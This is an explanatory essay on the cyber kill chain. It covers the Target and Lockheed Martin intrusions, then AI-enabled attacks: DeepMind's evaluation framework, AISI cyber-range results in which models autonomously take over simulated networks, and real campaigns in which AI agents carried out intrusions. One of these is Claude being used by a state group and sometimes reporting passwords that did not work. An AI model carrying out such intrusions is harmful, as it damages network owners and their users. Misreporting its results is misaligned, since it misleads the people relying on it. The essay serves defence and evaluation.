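The 2013 theft at Target is the best-known example. The attackers stole a password from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with access to Target's network, and entered the network on 12 November. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills with a program that copied card details. That day they also installed other malware to send the card details out of the network.

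Target had paid for defences at this point. Senate Commerce Committee staff cite reports that Target's FireEye monitoring system raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed their data-removal malware. Its antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed this and did not react to the alerts. The attackers began removing data on 2 December, so the team had about two days to act on the first FireEye alert before any card details were lost. Target learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. The thieves took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

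Two detection products worked here, but the response they both depended on failed. The alert had a generic name, and the Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system produced many of them. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, gave a slightly different account in testimony quoted in the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*. He said security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and the company was asking "hard questions" about their judgments.

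The Senate staff found possible missed opportunities at every stage, including better training at Fazio and a second login check for contractors. Their analysis is a useful list of weaknesses, but it doesn't show that one fix would have been enough. They worked from media reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, and did not know how the attackers got from the contractors' billing system to the tills. They also treated two intrusions as one chain, with Fazio as the victim in the early stages and Target in the later ones. Better security at Fazio might have sent the attackers to another contractor. Deleting the malware on 30 November would have been harder to get round quickly, but the attackers were still inside the network and could have tried again.

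Lockheed Martin reported a better outcome from an intrusion into its own network in 2011, a few months after attackers had broken into RSA, the maker of SecurID tokens, which provide an extra check at login. The intruder used a business partner's login, which included one of these tokens. Steve Adegbite told Dark Reading that the company's system for preventing data leaks refuses even logged-in users information they have no valid reason to see. Because the login was valid, stopping the intruder depended on the defences around the data.

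The case supports the idea that a late block can stop an intrusion the early defences missed. It is much weaker evidence for the kill chain itself. Adegbite was describing Lockheed Martin's own framework at a security conference, and the article includes no outside confirmation that the intruder took nothing. Strict limits on access might have produced the same result in a company that didn't use the kill chain. The role of the RSA theft is also uncertain. Some experts blamed it for another attempted attack on Lockheed Martin around that time, but the company never confirmed the connection.

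### Early stages or shared steps?

MITRE's *Active Defense Strategy for Cyber* (2012) divides the chain at the exploit, the point after which defenders are no longer preventing a foothold but responding to an incident. Stopping an attack early avoids the clean-up, and if the block fails, defenders still have several later chances. But attackers also have the most alternatives in the early steps, where they can easily change the sender, the lure or the targeted employee.

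A defender can instead guard a step that most routes share. The attackers in the Target breach had to reach the tills and get the card data out, no matter whom they had tricked at the company's contractors. Adegbite described a similar priority at Lockheed Martin, which still defended "the doors" but put much of its effort into cutting off attackers' objectives. In the model by Outkin and colleagues, improving detection at the end of the chain gives the best return because a successful attacker spends most of the time there. They also warn that a defender who misses the attacker at the last step has no other chance.

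Defenders can easily misjudge which step an attacker's routes share. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes experiments in which an AI model attacked simulated networks and other AI agents defended them. In a six-machine network with no defenders, the attacker captured all six planted targets. With a defender on the main web server, the supposed chokepoint, the attacker still captured four by entering through a second web server with the same flaw. When every machine was guarded, the attacker captured none.

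In a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 targets with no defence and between 18 and 21 when a defender guarded a single machine. One of the machines guarded this way was a real gateway to the databases, but guarding it made no difference because the attacker never got that far. Guarding all 30 again stopped everything, but it did so by making every server unreachable, presumably for legitimate users too, which the score doesn't take into account.

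In the same experiments, early detection helped little without a good response. In a more realistic company network, one defender took about two hours to notice the attacker but changed the administrators' passwords. The attacker still won, but it took 12 hours instead of four and took over six machines instead of 11. A second defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, but it left important passwords unchanged and accidentally locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

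These experiments test where to put defences, not whether teams that use the kill chain do better than teams that don't. *Cybercrime Kill Chain vs. Effectiveness of Defense Layers* (Frei and Artés, 2012) mentions the kill chain in its title, but it measured the effectiveness of security products such as firewalls and antivirus. No controlled or comparative test of the kill chain itself appears to have been published. The evidence that it stops attackers consists of arguments like the ones above and individual cases, most prominently from Lockheed Martin, which invented the model.

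### Making a stage too expensive

A defender may be able to deter attackers without making any stage impossible. In the invented example, an attacker needs about five attempts per success without the block and about 38 with it. If every attempt takes the same effort, a success takes about eight times as much effort with the block, and some attackers will decide the target isn't worth it.

Hutchins and colleagues left the attacker's costs and benefits to later research. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Meland, Sindre and Haga, 2020) presents a tool for estimating them. For each of the seven stages, an analyst lists the resources an attacker needs, such as a skill, a piece of equipment or a password. The attacker needs all of them, but each may have several alternatives, any one of which is enough. The minimum cost of the attack is the total cost of the cheapest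 alternative for each resource across all the stages.

To stop the attack, the defender has to make at least one resource too expensive, which means raising the price of its cheapest alternative. The paper's example is an attack on a ship's electronic navigation charts. The attacker needs a chart system to study. A hardware unit costs $10,000 to $30,000, but a much cheaper software simulation will also do, so making the hardware harder to buy would achieve little. Delivery is the expensive stage because the system has no internet connection, so the attacker has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. Connecting the system to the internet for updates would remove most of that protection.

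The tool also identifies possible attackers. The most probable one in this example is a state-sponsored "cyberwarrior", described in the tool as not limited by any costs. Making attacks more expensive would deter criminals and vandals, but under the tool's assumptions it would not deter the kind of attacker the kill chain was designed for. Real states have limits, if only on skilled people and time, so making each attack take more work may still reduce the number of targets they can attack at once.

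The prices are the researchers' own estimates, and the tool gave the ship example a very low confidence score. Eight security professionals who tried an early version agreed that seeing the required resources laid out would raise awareness of the threat, but some objected that defenders cannot make many of those resources unavailable. Meland and colleagues advise against using the method for attacks with many possible routes of different types. These are also the attacks in which a blocked attacker can most easily switch to another route.

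## What does the model show about AI-enabled attacks?

Attackers may gain capability, speed or scale by using AI. Evaluators call this gain *uplift*. The kill chain helps evaluators judge uplift because the same improvement can matter a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another.

### Why a puzzle score isn't enough

Evaluators often test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score shows that a model has certain skills, but not that an attacker who uses it will complete more intrusions. An attack may need dozens of steps in a row. If each of 32 steps had a 90% chance of success and the attacker couldn't retry any, the attacker would complete all of them only about 3% of the time. A low score can also mislead, because a model that fails every exploitation puzzle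 may still write convincing emails or sort through stolen files.

Ben Buchanan and co-authors were early to examine automated cyberattacks stage by stage, in a 2020 report. In a passage that Muller quotes, they call the kill chain "a checklist of tasks that attackers work through". An analyst can ask of each task whether AI makes it easier, and whether that task was holding attackers back before.

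### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a procedure in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's wider incident records, they first picked seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of other people's traffic, zero-day exploits and two common attacks on websites. Some fit the kill chain's seven stages only loosely. A denial-of-service attack, for instance, can overwhelm a website without anyone entering the network.

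They favoured attacks that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for a watch list, but it means the seven can't show how much AI changes attacks in general. The 12,000 records show what attackers wanted AI to do, such as research a target's staff or pick out sensitive documents, but not how much it helped them.

Next, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for each chain's bottlenecks, the stages whose difficulty, cost or time most limits an attacker. They used Mandiant's timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases, though the researchers concede that such estimates are subjective. They then chose tests that target the bottlenecks and proposed combining the results into a score for how much an AI model reduces the cost of each attack.

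Rodriguez and colleagues measure the cost of attacks because cost limits who can carry them out. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, so few attackers have the resources to look for one. If AI does part of the work, more attackers can try. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of groceries.

In March 2025 the researchers reported a trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. Models have since improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. On 1 December 2026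 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed.

The method has held up better than the score, but its last step is weak because turning a solve rate into a cost takes judgment. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often Gemini solved puzzles. It solved 40% of those about avoiding detection, but that does not make avoiding detection 40% cheaper. The samples were also small. Gemini's scores for reconnaissance (11%) and exploitation (6%) are consistent with one solved puzzle out of nine and one out of 16, so one more success would have doubled either score.

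### What a bottleneck is worth

The bottleneck greatly limits an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages but only a 10% chance of passing the seventh. The chance of completing the attack is then about 2.6%.

| What AI changes | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% |
| Raises the weak stage from 0.1 to 0.8 | 21% |
| Then makes one stage certain | 26% |
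| Instead raises all seven stages from 0.8 to 0.9 | 48% |

Removing the bottleneck multiplies the chance of success by eight. After that, perfecting one stage raises it by only a quarter, even though an AI model with a perfect score at that stage would look more impressive in a test. A modest improvement at every stage raises the chance more. AI could also help the attacker without changing any of these chances, by allowing more frequent attempts.

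Time works differently, because the hours at each stage add up instead of multiplying. An attack might last 100 hours, with 60 spent on one stage. If AI does that stage ten times as fast, the attack still takes 46 hours, and even if AI did it instantly, 40 hours would remain. A defender who needs 24 hours to notice and respond has time to stop the attack in both cases. If AI speeds up every stage tenfold, the attack takes 10 hours and ends before the defender can respond, even though AI has done nothing that a person could not do. A test of only one stage would not show that the whole attack had become faster than the defender's response.

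### Whole attacks in simulation

AISI therefore also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the range as modelled on an enterprise kill chain. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten.

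A month later, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished in six out of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this improvement would require the chance of success at each step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%, because small gains compound over a long chain. The newer version was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

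Both networks were easy targets. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. The models also started with network access, so the results show little about how well AI gets past the first few stages of Lockheed Martin's chain.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including separate zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines.

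| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | yes | yes | no |
| Defensive software | no | no | yes |
| Defenders who respond | no | no | no |
| Best result | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A defender who needed 24 hours from the start of the attack to stop it would usually have stopped GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety rules, and AISI said the results supported that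 rating.

Zero Energy is good evidence of new capability as well as speed. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But the network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was there to respond to alerts, one of the built-in Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer machines, so they could skip part of the chain. Zero Energy also differed from most real networks in having no cloud services or real users.

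### Real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, often between stages, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

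The share of the work done by humans is a poor measure of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. If the 10 to 20% that humans did includes decisions that only an experienced attacker can make, a novice with the same model may fail. Anthropic's figure shows how much labour the group saved, which matters most to an attacker with some skilled people but not enough.

Reports of AI-enabled attacks multiplied in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI by attackers in the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In the November edition, it judged that AI agents' role in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Between those editions, it reported a campaign in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors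 are using AI*. The group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, covers attackers who run such agents using ready-made frameworks similar to those that security testers use.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found much the same. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues investigated an attacker who used AI agents to breach a company's network within hours (*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, 2026). Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers intrusions that used Cairn, an agent framework that anyone can download.

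*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, taken from Unit 42's report of 24 November. Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each one, the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application, a familiar method, and then handed over to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or roughly one every ten seconds. This slightly overstates the pace, because the agent spread those 140 minutes over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days.

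In these campaigns, the agents mostly explored the network and moved through it, activities that the original kill chain groups together in its last stage. An evaluator therefore needs the finer divisions of ATT&CK or Pols's model to see which parts of that work AI has made faster.

### Faster, or newly capable?

In real cases so far, AI has mostly added speed and scale. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that the agents used standard tools. Steve Wallin of IBM also stresses speed and scale in an interview with Townsend (2026), *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*. The campaign analysed in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) may be an exception, because the attackers used custom malware. But skilled attackers wrote custom malware long before AI, so the malware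 alone doesn't show that AI added a new ability.

The distinction also depends on the attacker. If AI lets someone use an old technique they could never have carried out alone, Rodriguez and colleagues count this as an increase in capability. None of the published cases compares the same attacker with and without AI, so they can't show how many of the intrusions would have happened without it.

The published cases don't show how common AI-enabled attacks are. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that all attackers could be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", while a security specialist in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* said in August that AI attacks were still rare. Both may be right if most attackers use AI for a task or two and few let it run the intrusion. The companies that publish these cases also sell protection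 against such attacks, and they can report only what somebody noticed. An AI agent that works quietly may look like an ordinary intruder or escape notice altogether.

### What defenders can still see

An agent has to log in, search machines and copy data out just as a person does, and these actions leave the same records. Agents have also left traces of their own. Faisal mentions scripts the agent ran that contained section headings and notes on its reasoning. Attackers can delete these as easily as they can change a sender's address, so defenders shouldn't expect them to last. The pace of the commands may be a more durable indicator, because an attacker who slows the agent down to look human gives up some of the advantage of using it.

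The early stages still matter too. Fixing the holes in the web applications would have blocked that route for the attackers in Unit 42's campaigns, however capable their agents were. Peter Haigh writes in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but the centre's practical advice is familiar. It recommends exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

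AI does more to weaken the argument that attackers will reuse their tools, because it makes code much easier to rewrite. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware families that use a language model while they run, in some cases to disguise their own code, though it called the practice "still nascent". If every copy of a program is different, a hash taken from one attack won't match the copy used in the next.

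Other things remain hard to replace. Attackers still have to rent or steal servers and accounts, and in the March 2009 case a repeated login address, rather than a repeated file, linked the delivery of the last two emails. Attackers who share a framework such as Cairn may also share patterns of behavior that come from it, which gives defenders something new to look for. These patterns can help defenders detect an intrusion, but can also make it harder to tell whose campaign it belongs to, because they point to everyone who uses the framework.

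### What an AI developer can stop

If an attacker prepares an attack with a model that runs on an AI developer's servers, the developer may see reconnaissance and weaponization, the stages mostly hidden from network owners. The developer can see the requests, the account behind them and any other targets the attacker is pursuing from it. It can then refuse the requests, close the account or warn the victims, possibly before anything reaches their networks. Anthropic closed the accounts it found in 2025 and notified the affected organisations. According to SecurityBrief, Google has disabled accounts and other assets in several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems.

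This layer is useful because it fails for different reasons from a firewall or an antivirus program. But the developer doesn't see the victim's network, and an attacker's request may look much like one from a tester hired by the network's owner. Attackers can also use real customers' accounts. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who got into a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services in it, so the developer would have seen a paying customer using its product.

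A developer cannot see what attackers do with a model they download and run on their own machines. In 2025 AISI found that such open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It warned that open-weight models may not match the best models' recent jumps as quickly. Any delay gives defenders time to prepare, but an attacker whose account has been closed may be able to switch to an open-weight model that is only somewhat weaker.

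The Zero Energy results can't show how well developers' safeguards work, because AISI ran the models with those safeguards switched off.

### Does AI make a linear model obsolete?

Some stages of an attack still depend on earlier ones when an AI agent carries it out, because the agent can't copy data from a machine it has no way to reach. Some security firms argue that AI agents undermine the stage model because they change course as they go and move too fast for a defender to follow them stage by stage. But human attackers also change course, and in 2017 Pols found them skipping and repeating stages. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* still uses stages, and predicts that attackers will build a specialised agent for each one and link the agents into a chain.

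The point about speed is stronger. In August 2026 CyberScoop quoted Rubin, a Unit 42 executive, as saying that existing defences "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks." An analyst who finds one stage and works backwards needs time to do so before the attacker finishes the next. Target's security team failed to act even with two days' warning. An AI agent that gets through a network in a few hours may leave no time for a person to read the alert, let alone reconstruct the attack.

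Defenders can still use the stages to decide where to look and what to block, but they may have to let software do the blocking. That can cause outages, as when the AI defenders in experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made every server unreachable.
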